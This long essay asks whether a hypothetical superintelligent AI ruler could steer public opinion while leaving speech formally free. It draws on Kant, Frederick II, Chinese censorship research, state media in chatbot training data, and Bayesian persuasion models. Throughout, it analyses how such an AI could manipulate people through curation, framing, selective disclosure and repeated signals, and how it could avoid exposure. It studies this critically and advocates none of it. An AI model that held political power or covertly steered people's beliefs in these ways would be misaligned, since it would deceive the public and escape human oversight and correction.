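# Free Discussion Under a Superintelligent Ruler Who Can Steer Its Conclusions

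## What did Kant's bargain of free argument for obedience assume about the ruler?

Free discussion, in the ordinary legal sense, means that people may say and publish what they think without the state banning it or punishing them. A ruler can fully respect that freedom and still control what people conclude. Suppose a citizen writes a pamphlet against a new tax. The state does not censor the pamphlet or punish her for it, but the ruler decides who sees it and what they read next. If most of those readers end up in favour of the tax, it is hard to say whether her argument failed to persuade them or never got a fair hearing.

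No human ruler has held that kind of control over a whole reading public, but a superintelligent ruler might. Such a ruler, which some writers call a "sovereign", is an AI that holds final political authority and is far more capable than any human or human institution. None exists, so claims about one are inferences from weaker cases. One such case is the bargain that the philosopher Immanuel Kant described in 1784, in which the subjects of an absolute king may argue about whatever they like but must obey him.

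### Argue, but obey

Kant, in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), defines enlightenment as a person's way out of "immaturity", the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. People bring this immaturity on themselves when they have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. It is comfortable to rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for diet, and there are always guardians willing to take on the work. Few people escape immaturity alone, but Kant has much more hope for a public. If a public has freedom, he thinks its enlightenment is "almost inevitable", because a few people, even among the guardians, will think for themselves and spread the habit.

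The freedom he asks for is narrower than it sounds. It covers what he calls the public use of reason, meaning what a person writes as a scholar for the whole reading world. The private use of reason is what a person does in a post that someone has entrusted to him, and there the state may restrict him a good deal. An officer must carry out his orders, but he may publish his criticisms of how the army works. A taxpayer must pay, and may then argue in print that the tax is unjust. A clergyman must teach his congregation the creed of the church that employs him, while telling the reading public where he thinks the creed is mistaken. (The labels trip up modern readers: a sermon counts as private however many people hear it.)

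Kant attributes the bargain to one ruler, plainly Frederick II of Prussia: "Argue as much as you want and about what you want, but obey!" Michel Foucault, in an essay that borrows Kant's title, *What is Enlightenment?*, called this a contract of rational despotism with free reason. Subjects may argue freely, and in return the ruler gets order, with soldiers marching and taxes coming in whatever people publish. Kant thinks only a ruler with a large, disciplined army can safely make this offer, and that a republic would not dare to. He admits the paradox that a people with less civil freedom may have more room to think.

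The public gradually gains enlightenment and then political influence. In the essay's last paragraph, Kant says that free thinking slowly changes a people's mentality, makes them better able to act freely, and eventually influences even the principles of government. He sketches how this could work in a church. The existing order stays in place while clergymen and others publish their criticisms of it. Once enough people share the new insight, they jointly bring a proposal to the crown, which protects the congregations that want to change.

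One can object that this bargain gives the public little. *Argue, or obey?*, in the magazine First Things, complains that Kant shrinks the public to "a public of minds, or at best of books and readers", who must obey as soon as they try to act on a thought. That seems right. Kant's subjects have no vote and may not refuse an order, so they can gain from the bargain only through what readers think after reading. A ruler who controlled what readers think would control everything the public gains from it.

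### The freedom of the pen

Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant defended the bargain again, this time by appealing to the ruler's ignorance. He forbids rebellion absolutely, even against a ruler who has become a tyrant, but he still thinks the people have rights against the head of state and need a way to assert them without force. He argues that a subject who will not resist must be able to assume that the ruler means him no injustice. If the ruler means well, any injustice he does must come from error, or from not foreseeing what a law would lead to. The citizen must therefore be free to say in public what seems wrong with the ruler's measures. Kant says that denying this freedom would mean supposing that the ruler cannot make mistakes or be ignorant of anything, and so "is more than a human being".

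Kant is arguing against Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who held that a sovereign owes his subjects nothing by contract. Kant replies that a ruler who silences his subjects also harms himself, because he never learns of things he would have put right. He concludes that freedom of the pen is "the only safeguard of the rights of the people". Daniela Tafani, in *The sole palladium of the people's rights*, places that phrase in a century of campaigns for a free press and reads it as a claim to a standing counterpower, able to monitor, judge and ultimately overturn the state. A power to overturn the state is hard to reconcile with Kant's 1793 text, which allows public judgement but rules out resistance. On either reading, subjects who lose freedom of the pen have no other safeguard for their rights.

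Kant meant "more than a human being" as an absurdity, but the phrase at least partly describes a superintelligent ruler. Such a ruler would be far more capable than any human but not necessarily infallible, and people may well know things about their own lives that it has missed. Still, the argument from the ruler's ignorance gets weaker as the ruler's knowledge grows. A ruler that could work out its subjects' grievances without reading their pamphlets would have little need of pamphlets as a source of information.

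Other parts of the essay hold up better because they do not depend on the ruler being ignorant. Kant says that each person needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion he lives under is lawful. He also calls paternal government the greatest despotism conceivable, even when the ruler is kind, because it treats subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. He returns to the point in *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), where he asks why no ruler has ever dared to say openly that the people have no rights against him. He answers that the announcement would rouse every subject, even if they had lived until then like "docile sheep" under an understanding master. But this safeguard relies on the ruler making an announcement, which a ruler that shaped opinion quietly would never have to do.

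### The ruler who stays out of the argument

Both defences assume that the ruler does not supply the arguments, though Kant never lists this among his conditions. In his account, people write, others read and change their views, and the government hears their combined opinions. If the ruler has arranged what people read, the opinions it hears are partly its own, and it learns less from them than it appears to. The public's slow influence on the principles of government then becomes the ruler's influence on itself.

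Kant comes close to stating the premise once, when he writes in *What is Enlightenment?* that people work their way out of barbarity "if only intentional artifices are not made to hold them in it" (Lewis White Beck's translation). The public's main reason to accept the bargain is that enlightenment is nearly inevitable, and that holds only where nobody in power is deliberately working against it.

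Elsewhere Kant recognizes that opinions can restrain people as well as laws can. A revolution may bring down a despot, he writes, but it cannot reform a way of thinking, and new prejudices will then "serve as a leash for the great unthinking mass". He is writing about revolution rather than royal propaganda, but the same reasoning applies to any ruler who can plant a prejudice. Kant does see a natural check on this, because prejudices come back to harm the people who planted them. A public that has learned its guardians' dogmas may force the guardians to live by them too. Human guardians run that risk because they cannot keep adjusting what a whole population believes. It is much less clear that a superintelligent ruler would run it, since a ruler that could correct its subjects' opinions week by week might never lose control of them.

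Kant also says that a monarch lowers himself by supervising the writings in which his subjects try to clarify their ideas, even when he acts on his own highest insight. Kant supports this with a Latin saying that means "Caesar is not above the grammarians". The historian Avi Lifschitz shows in *Philosophy and Political Agency in the Writings of Frederick II of Prussia* that Kant was quoting Frederick's own words back to him. In an essay of 1780, the king had toyed with reforming German pronunciation to make it more melodious, but conceded that people would go on talking as they always had even if the Holy Roman Emperor and all his Electors decreed the change.

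Frederick used the tag to admit that he lacked the power, and Kant turned it into a rule about what a monarch ought not to do. Both the king's lack of power and the rule protected Prussian readers. The subjects of a superintelligent ruler might have only the rule, because a ruler that chose what everyone heard and read could probably change how they spoke without decreeing anything.

### How well Frederick kept the bargain

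Frederick, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, explicitly endorsed the premise. In 1777 he wrote that one would have to be insane to imagine that people ever gave a ruler the power to direct their thoughts. Lifschitz recounts that his practice was mixed. A British physician who visited Berlin in the 1770s found people discussing contentious political subjects as freely as in a London coffee-house, and even pamphlets against the king's part in the partition of Poland circulated. Military affairs were more sensitive. The writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, who had left Prussia, dismissed Berlin's freedom as the freedom to publish as much nonsense against religion as one liked, in "the most slavish state in Europe". His friend Friedrich Nicolai, a Berlin publisher, answered that Prussians lacked political freedom, as anyone would under an absolute monarch, but had a scholarly freedom that Austrians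 could envy. Lifschitz thinks Nicolai was better placed to judge, and Nicolai's distinction is nearly the same as the one Kant drew fifteen years later.

The king was less scrupulous about staying out of the argument. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Elisabeth Décultot, 2023) quotes a letter of 1770 in which he excuses leaders who use illusions to bring large numbers of people to a common goal. Later that decade he made the Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences set a prize question on whether deceiving the people is useful to them. It drew 42 essays, more than any other Prussian Academy contest of the century, and the academicians split the prize between a writer who answered yes and one who answered no. The debate was free by any legal test, but the king, rather than the academicians, had chosen the question.

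Frederick could also steer discussion more crudely. In March 1767, when Berlin was full of rumours of war, he wrote a false report of a storm at Potsdam with hailstones the size of pumpkins, and one of the city's newspapers printed it. A professor at Wittenberg later published a treatise on the phenomenon. Frederick had given people something other than war to talk about, without silencing anyone.

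His successor, Frederick William II, broke the bargain by openly restricting what people could say. The *Edict on Religion* of July 1788, the work of his minister Johann Christoph von Wöllner, promised every subject freedom of conscience so long as he kept his particular opinions to himself. It threatened Protestant clergy with dismissal if they spread certain errors, whether in office "or in some other way, publicly or secretly", which removed the freedom Kant had claimed for clergymen writing as scholars. A censorship edict followed that December.

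In 1794 Wöllner sent Kant a letter of reproof, and Kant promised not to lecture or publish on religion, as Wood and di Giovanni describe in their introduction to a modern edition of Kant's late work. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), Kant considered himself free of the promise when the king died in 1797.

Historians disagree about what the edicts were for. A revisionist study, *Kant's Religion and Prussian Religious Policy* (2005), treats them as continuing a long-standing policy that secured toleration by regulating the public churches, and the censorship of Kant as a by-product. Either way, nothing guaranteed the bargain. Prussia had no written constitution or representative body, and as Lifschitz observes, Frederick's reforms depended on Frederick himself.

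The breach was at least easy to see, because Kant had a letter. He knew who had silenced him and on what subject, and he could outlive the man responsible. A superintelligent ruler that wanted the same result could let him publish and ensure that hardly anyone took him seriously. He would then have no letter as evidence, and the ruler would quite possibly never die.

### Steering, and two questions about it

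The ruler could respond to the citizen's pamphlet against the tax in several ways. It might publish a reply that wins readers over, which is persuasion. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether by good means or bad. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, as when the reply plays on one reader's fear of illness and another's dislike of his neighbours. Curation is choosing, ordering and recommending what people see, such as leaving the pamphlet available but putting three better-written answers in front of it. Framing is presenting the same matter so that some considerations stand out and others recede, for instance by getting everyone to call the tax a hospital contribution.

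Steering means using persuasion, curation or framing to bring people to a conclusion the ruler has chosen in advance. It doesn't require lying. Merely taking part in a debate, as governments do all the time, is not steering. Citizens' speech stays formally free under steering because no law forbids it and no penalty follows, whatever happens to its audience.

Two questions follow. The first, a question of fact, is whether a superintelligent ruler can steer discussion while leaving speech formally free. The evidence comes from human governments, mathematical models and experiments with present-day AI, not from such a ruler. The second is whether discussion would then have lost its point. Showing that the ruler can steer discussion would not settle this, because the answer depends on what discussion is for. John Stuart Mill, Philip Pettit and others disagree with Kant about that. If the ruler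 leads someone to a true belief by reasons she can check for herself, she may have most of what Kant wanted for her, or she may still depend on a guardian, though a better one.

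## Have human rulers steered opinion while leaving people free to talk?

Several rulers have steered opinion while letting people talk, but none has left speech entirely free. The governments that researchers have studied most closely also ban some material and punish some speakers, so it is hard to tell how much the steering achieved by itself. China is the best documented case, partly because emails leaked from one of its propaganda offices.

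### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three methods in her book *Censored* (2018). Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading something. Friction raises the time or money it takes to reach information. Flooding means publishing material that distracts, confuses or dilutes. The citizen with the pamphlet against the new tax would face fear if the police visited her, friction if her pamphlet took a minute to load, and flooding if a thousand cheerful posts about the harvest appeared the day she published it.

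Fear works only if people know about it, but friction and flooding can work without anyone noticing. Roberts said in a 2018 interview with The Monkey Cage, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that both reroute people online without making the censorship obvious.

China uses all three methods, on different people. Roberts told Asia Experts Forum, in *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), that the government uses fear particularly against journalists and prominent social media users. Ordinary readers are more likely to meet friction, such as a search engine that leaves out certain results. The Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, also works largely by friction, because anyone can get round it with software that is free or costs up to $25 a month. By one estimate, only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such software. The state can disrupt these tools, and it disrupts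 some of the cheaper ones during the annual session of the People's Congress, but it lets them work for most of the year.

Roberts argues in *Censored* that censorship people can get around serves the Chinese government better than a complete block would. She describes this kind of censorship as a tax on information, because getting around it takes effort. Few people will make even a small effort to reach news they have no particular wish to read.

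Censorship that makes information inconvenient to reach fails when people suddenly have a reason to put up with the inconvenience. Roberts calls this the method's Achilles heel. In September 2014 China blocked Instagram, and many users got software that let them reach it again. They then moved quickly from pictures of pop stars to banned political websites, according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship*.

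### Posts that change the subject

Flooding is harder to study because it succeeds when nobody can tell it from ordinary talk. People had long suspected the Chinese state of hiring up to two million writers to post comments under false identities. They called these writers the "50-cent party", after the fee supposedly paid per comment, and nearly everyone assumed they argued with the government's critics.

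In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) draws on 43,757 posts extracted from 2,341 of these emails, which the writers had sent in to claim credit for their assignments. Nearly all the writers were government employees, and there was no sign that anyone paid them by the comment.

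The posts hardly ever contained arguments. King and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 by hand and found none that disputed a critic's views or taunted a foreign country. They estimated that about 80% of the whole archive was cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs and exhortations to work harder. The posts came in bursts, some of which followed trouble. After riots at Shanshan in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the district office sent an email at 5.30 p.m. flagging three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had told the city government that it had put up hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. Frederick had used a single newspaper story about hailstones for a similar purpose in 1767.

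Zhanggong might have been unusual, so King and colleagues looked for similar accounts in a random sample of 100 counties elsewhere. They found a similar mix of posts, with 4% arguing. They then messaged suspected writers, complimented them on a comment and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official phrase for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known writers from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

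They estimate that 448 million posts are fabricated across the country each year. They started from the 30,215 posts in one year of the leak and multiplied by about five, because they had found five times as many suspect accounts in the district as the leak mentioned. They then scaled up by the number of internet users, first to the province and then to China. The figure is rough. The two scaling steps use different counts of the province's internet users, and applying the district's rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 330 million. Either number is small beside the 80 billion or so posts that people wrote on commercial platforms each year, and about half of the fabricated posts went to government websites instead.

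King and colleagues' study is strong evidence that a state tried to steer discussion on a huge scale. It provides almost no evidence about whether the attempt worked, because the researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted people.

They think the posts avoid argument because arguing with people rarely ends an argument and often annoys them, whereas changing the subject lets the argument die down. The government also finds complaints useful, because it has to supervise some 700,000 village-level units and online criticism helps it judge which local officials are failing. It therefore tolerates a great deal of criticism and concentrates on suppressing talk that might bring crowds onto the streets. This is fairly close to Kant's bargain, and the ruler keeps to it for one of the reasons Kant gave, his need for information.

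### Foreign news that students did not open

If friction keeps people from foreign news, removing it should change what they read. To test this, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and set aside the 331 who already had software for getting round the Great Firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools available, which took less than a minute to set up. The students knew that the service logged their visits to foreign websites.

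Only 55% of those who received nothing beyond the subscription ever activated it. Of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86% activated it within a week, so inattention does not explain the lower rate. Those who used the software went mainly to sites such as Google and YouTube. Fewer than 5% of active users read foreign news regularly, and students spent close to zero time on it on average.

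Chen and Yang also sent some of the students newsletters. For the first two months, these described foreign news outlets and explained how differently they covered sensitive events, but this didn't change what students read. Over the next two months, the newsletters included four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find through the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students began to read the paper, and they were still reading it when the experiment ended, 13 months after the last quiz. The lasting increase averaged 3.4 minutes a week across all students who had received both the subscription and the newsletters. By comparison, the paper's paying American subscribers spend only about 13 minutes a week on its site. When the free subscriptions ran out, 23% of these students paid to renew.

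Chen and Yang found that reading changed what the students thought. Compared with the control group, they knew more about censored events, trusted the government less and were gloomier about the economy. They were also more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, though no more likely to plan on protesting. On a combined measure, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. Some of the knowledge reached roommates, who were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about a sensitive event if the reader they lived with knew of it. Chen and Yang calculated that this spread was too small to inform the whole student body, given how few students had access before the experiment.

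Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When asked directly, 69% of students said they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure was practically the same when the survey concealed individual answers.

A ruler can therefore leave a source free and easy to reach and lose very little, as long as people expect little from it. But the study is limited evidence that steering works. The students had grown up under censorship, which may be why they expected so little, and nobody knows whether a state that began with an open press could produce the same indifference. Ten dollars in prizes was also enough to overcome that indifference in many of them. And students at elite universities may be more or less indifferent than other Chinese citizens.

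### Dictators who manage their reputations

Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that a class of recent rulers has survived mainly by managing information. Rulers like Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary kept elections and some opposition and tried to seem competent, whereas Stalin and Mao terrorized people and demanded belief in an ideology. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide proposed death threats against one station's owner, Montesinos called the idea clumsy. He stripped the man of his citizenship instead, and the man lost his station under rules against foreign ownership of the media.

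Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) models this kind of rule as a game. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small, informed elite can tell which, but the public has to infer it from living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to publish in independent media. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can pay for propaganda, censorship, the elite's silence or police, but each uses money that could have raised living standards. The public draws reasonable conclusions from the information that reaches it, but can still be wrong about the ruler.

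Guriev and Treisman's data cover leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Guriev and Treisman also counted words in leaders' speeches. Words about violence made up 1.41% of the old-style dictators' vocabulary, 0.51% of the informational autocrats' and 0.65% of the democrats'.

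These figures show that dictators became less violent and now talk more like elected politicians, but not that reputation keeps them in office. Guriev and Treisman mention other causes of the decline in violence, including international pressure and the end of the Cold War. Gallup polling is more relevant here. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of the government in democracies, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical of it and are more aware of censorship. We would expect this pattern if propaganda worked mainly on people who could not see through it.

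Speech under these rulers is less free than it appears. They prosecute critics for offences unrelated to their criticism, such as illegal elk hunting in one case, and some return to open repression, as Turkey may have done after the 2016 coup attempt.

### State media in the answers of chatbots

Many people now ask AI chatbots questions, and governments also have some influence over the answers. The large language models behind chatbots learn from enormous collections of web text. State media can easily end up in those collections because it is plentiful and usually free, while many independent publishers charge readers or block the programs that gather text.

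Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced the effect in China by searching the Chinese part of a large open training collection for long runs of words matching news the state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of documents matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had already spread beyond its source.

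They then trained a small open model further on such articles. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China was a democratic country.

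Answers from commercial models are consistent with this. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that human judges could compare them blind. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. When the question was unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese-language answer about half the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are each spoken mostly in that country, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Messing (2026), a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern.

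The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and companies do not disclose what they train on. People who write in Chinese may also think better of China for reasons other than propaganda. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, and Waight and colleagues base their argument on all six studies together. They believe the influence has been unintended so far, but point out that governments now have a reason to seek it.

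*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows that government-controlled outlets can come to supply more of the state-media text collected from the web without any new effort by a state. Their share of state-media pages in a large English web collection rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect text. All state media together makes up only about 0.2% of that English collection, but it supplies nearly 18% of the Uyghur text in a companion collection. Li and colleagues also found that when a model looks up a country's state media before answering a question about disputed territory, its answer shifts towards that country's claim.

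Developers can filter a state's propaganda out of a model's training data, but only if they know which state to look for. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian state propaganda on the grounds that Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects.

### What held these rulers back

Cost is the limit a superintelligent ruler would most plausibly escape. A person wrote each of the Zhanggong posts, and King and colleagues found no sign of automation. A superintelligent ruler could presumably write something different for every reader at almost no expense. It should also target people less clumsily than a government whose block on Instagram led pop fans to learn how to evade censorship, though how much tailoring adds to persuasion is a question for experiments.

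Human rulers who steer opinion risk being exposed by their own staff. Everything King and colleagues learned began with one leak. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that apparently implicated President Leonid Kuchma in a journalist's killing set off demonstrations that ultimately led to the Orange Revolution. Exposure matters because people may resent being steered. When an early draft of the Chinese study became news, a state-run newspaper replied that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for opinion guidance, but 63% of posts on the platform Weibo that took a position were critical. A superintelligent ruler that did its own steering would have no clerks to leak its emails, but it could still be exposed if it relied on other AI systems or on engineers who could read its records.

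A superintelligent ruler of one country would still face rival sources in the foreign press, but a ruler of the whole world would not. Even where rival sources exist, they might not help much. People may not read them, as in Beijing, and a rival AI that had learned from a web full of the ruler's material might repeat the ruler's views while seeming independent. Guriev and Treisman's public also relies on an elite that can recognize incompetence. There may be no such elite if the ruler understands its policies better than any human expert does.

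In China, the government's ignorance of what people think protects critics. That protection would weaken under a ruler that already knew their grievances, and so would Kant's argument, which also depends on the ruler's ignorance.

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, which presents an earlier version of their model, Guriev and Treisman found that incompetent dictators last only while economic shocks are not too large, because people notice when they are getting poorer. A superintelligent ruler would also have trouble explaining away bad results, but it might be good at running an economy. Its subjects would then be right to think it competent, and they could learn little from their prosperity about things they could not check against their own lives, such as whether it ought to go on ruling them.

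## Can a ruler who never lies steer people who reason well?

The propaganda office in Zhanggong posted under false names, and most of the Beijing students never looked at the foreign news they could have read. But even an honest ruler can steer people who pay attention and reason well. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that someone who decides what gets investigated can change the decisions of a perfectly rational audience without telling it anything false, even if the audience knows exactly what the persuader wants. There is a limit to how far this can go, and we can calculate it.

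### An inquiry that the ruler designs

In the original example, a prosecutor tries to get a judge to convict, but the same numbers work for the tax in the citizen's pamphlet. Suppose the public thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the tax is a good policy. People mind approving a bad tax as much as rejecting a good one, so they will approve it if that probability reaches 0.5. The ruler wants approval whether the tax is good or bad. It doesn't yet know which is true, but it can commission an inquiry, and it has to publish the result.

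If the ruler commissions nothing, the public rejects the tax. If it commissions an inquiry that always finds the truth, the public approves 30% of the time. The ruler does best with an inquiry that always reports "good" when the tax is good, but when the tax is bad reports "good" with probability 3/7 and "bad" otherwise.

Of 100 taxes like this one, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The inquiry reports "good" for all 30 good taxes and for 30 of the bad ones. A "good" report is therefore right half the time, which puts the public's belief that the tax is good at exactly 0.5, and people approve it. (The model assumes that people who are exactly undecided do what the ruler wants. Without that assumption, the ruler could get almost the same result from a slightly more accurate inquiry.) The other 40 taxes get a "bad" report, which is always right, and people reject them. The public therefore approves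 60 of the 100 taxes, even though it knows that only 30 are good.

The ruler's inquiry doesn't help people make better decisions, even though its report is honest and they draw the correct conclusion from it. Without the inquiry, they would reject all 100 taxes and be right about 70. With it, they are right about the 40 they reject and about 30 of the 60 they approve, which is also 70.

No inquiry can push approval above 60%, because a rational person's belief after an inquiry must, on average, equal their belief before it. If you could expect an inquiry to make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already. Here the public has a 60% chance of ending up at 0.5 and a 40% chance of ending up at zero, which averages to the 0.3 it started with. The public approves only if its belief is at least 0.5, so approval more than 60% of the time would raise the average above 0.3.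 The ceiling is the starting belief divided by the belief required for approval. It would be 20% for a public that started at 0.1, and 40% for one that started at 0.3 but required a belief of 0.75.

This ceiling applies to each reader, but a ruler that needs only a majority can get around it by giving different readers different reports. Suppose it runs a separate test for each reader. If the tax is good, every test reports "good". If the tax is bad, then six times out of seven a random half of the readers get "good" and the other half get "bad", and one time in seven everyone gets "bad". Each reader still has a 3/7 chance of a "good" report on a bad tax, so a reader who gets "good" is right to put the probability that the tax is good at 0.5 and approve. But half the public approves of a bad tax six times out of seven. If half is enough, the tax passes 90% of the time overall.

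The trick works only if readers do not share their reports. Anyone who saw a neighbour's "bad" report would know that the tax was bad. Free conversation therefore helps even people who reason perfectly, provided the ruler does not also arrange who talks to whom.

### Why the ruler needs to be trusted

The 60% ceiling assumes that the public knows how the inquiry works, that the ruler has to report what it finds, and that people update their beliefs correctly. The duty to report helps the ruler because it is the reason people believe the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with the same rational audience would serve the persuader better, so 60% is also an upper limit for a ruler that cannot bind itself. They point to real cases that come close to such a duty. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical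 journals consider a clinical trial only if its organizers registered it before enrolling anyone.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the case in between, where the duty to report holds only some of the time. A central bank reports on the economy. With some probability it follows its official procedure, and otherwise it releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. A firm reads the report and decides how much to invest, without knowing whether the bank followed the procedure.

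The same idea changes the tax example. If the inquiry office is independent at least 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, the ruler can still win approval 60% of the time by making the official procedure more accurate, which makes up for the "good" reports the ruler dictates. If the office is independent less often than that, a "good" report can never bring belief up to 0.5, so a rational public ignores the reports and never approves.

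So a ruler that nobody can check may persuade careful people less than a ruler with independent statisticians. This is somewhat reassuring about a superintelligent ruler, because its subjects might be unable to tell whether it had followed its own procedures. But it also gives such a ruler a reason to let people verify some of what it does, since every real safeguard on its honesty would make its carefully designed inquiries more persuasive.

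### Evidence that nobody sees

Rulers can usually choose to say nothing. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published studies of senders who must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. Publishing good news and withholding bad news fails if readers are suspicious enough.

Suppose an inquiry gives the tax a mark from 1 to 10, readers know that the ruler has the mark, and the ruler hides any mark below 6. Readers will assume that a hidden mark is about 3, the average of 1 to 5, so the ruler would do better to publish a 4 or a 5. Once it does, readers will assume that a hidden mark is about 2, so the ruler will publish a 3 too, and then a 2. In the end the ruler hides only a 1, and readers know that a hidden mark is a 1.

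People in experiments are not this suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. In politics, such feedback would mean repeatedly learning how policies had turned out, and a ruler that curated the news would have much control over that too.

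In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether the problem is ignorance of the sender's strategy. Participants were told exactly how a computer would select their information, and could start only after answering questions about it correctly. They had to estimate the average of six numbers, which the computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and they earned more for accurate estimates. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, but not all of those on the other side.

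Suppose a participant guesses high and sees 130, 110, 130 and 150, with two numbers hidden. The hidden numbers must be below 100, and so are 70 on average. The best estimate is 110, but many people averaged only the visible numbers, which gives 130. Among participants with a stable way of answering, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. A short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, so many people had simply not thought of them. Enke also found that harder arithmetic made people neglect the hidden numbers more, even when it was no harder to work out what those numbers were. A ruler could presumably exploit this by making a subject complicated.

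The ceiling disappears if readers ignore what is missing. Suppose the ruler commissions many small studies of the tax, each of which comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if the tax is good and 0.4 if it is bad. It publishes three favourable studies and withholds the rest. Readers who think these three are the only studies will raise their probability that the tax is good from 0.3 to 0.39, then 0.49, then 0.59, and approve it. If the tax is bad, the ruler will need seven or eight studies on average to get three favourable ones, but it will always get them eventually, so it can win approval every time without publishing anything false.

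Repetition works in a similar way. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a sender with unlimited signals can make readers believe whatever it likes if those readers don't realize that their sources might be connected.

If an inquiry always reports "good" on a good tax, but also does so 95% of the time on a bad one, a single "good" report is very weak evidence. It raises a reader's belief that the tax is good only from 0.3 to about 0.31. But if 17 outlets carry that report and readers treat each copy as a separate finding, their belief passes 0.5. The tax would then win approval 96.5% of the time. Levy and colleagues found that the owner of several news outlets can bias readers in this way even when the readers judge each outlet correctly on its own. A ruler that ran every outlet, or supplied the material from which every chatbot learned,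 would be in the same position as that owner.

### Choosing the question

Frederick II chose the question for his Academy's prize contest and let the essayists answer it as they liked. A ruler can gain by choosing the question even if every answer is complete and honest. Suppose the public's best guess is that a proposed tax will do one unit more harm than good. Its effects on hospitals and on small shops could each, independently, turn out two units better or two units worse than people expect, with equal odds. If the ruler has someone study hospitals alone, people approve the tax when the news is good, which is half of the time. If it has someone study both, people approve only when both come out well, which is a quarter of the time. A ruler who wants the tax approved will therefore order a thorough study of hospitals and no study of shops.

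Bardhi's *Attributes* (2024) analyses a more general version, in which an agent picks which attributes of a complex project to investigate in order to influence someone else's decision. The agent and the decision-maker disagree about how much each attribute matters. Attributes can resemble one another, so people who learn about one also learn something about others that nobody has examined.

A rational public would remember that nobody had looked at the shops, and the general ceiling would still hold, because studying only one question is one of the inquiries the ruler might design. But Enke's participants forgot about numbers they knew existed, and it must be even easier to forget a question nobody has raised. Months of argument about hospitals might also frame the issue, leading people to think that hospitals mattered most in judging the tax. The model assumes that people's standards of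 judgement are fixed, so its ceiling doesn't limit a ruler that can change them.

### When a rival can investigate too

A second persuader with the opposite aim can undo this steering. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer to the example of the prosecutor and the judge. The only stable outcome is then full disclosure of the truth. In the tax example, approval falls from 60% to 30%, and the public is right every time.

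This happens because either side can add information but neither can take it away. Suppose the ruler's inquiry has brought the public's belief that a tax is good to 0.5. An opponent can commission a follow-up that proves a few of the good taxes to be good and finds nothing about the rest. Belief about the rest then falls just below 0.5, and the public rejects them. The ruler now wants more evidence published so that the public will accept the remaining good ones. The opponent can respond again, and the process stops only when there is nothing left to reveal.

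In laboratory experiments, Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found strong support for the model with one sender. The sender used a noisy test, and the receiver followed the sender's suggestions. When two senders competed by revealing information in turn, they revealed more in total than the single sender had.

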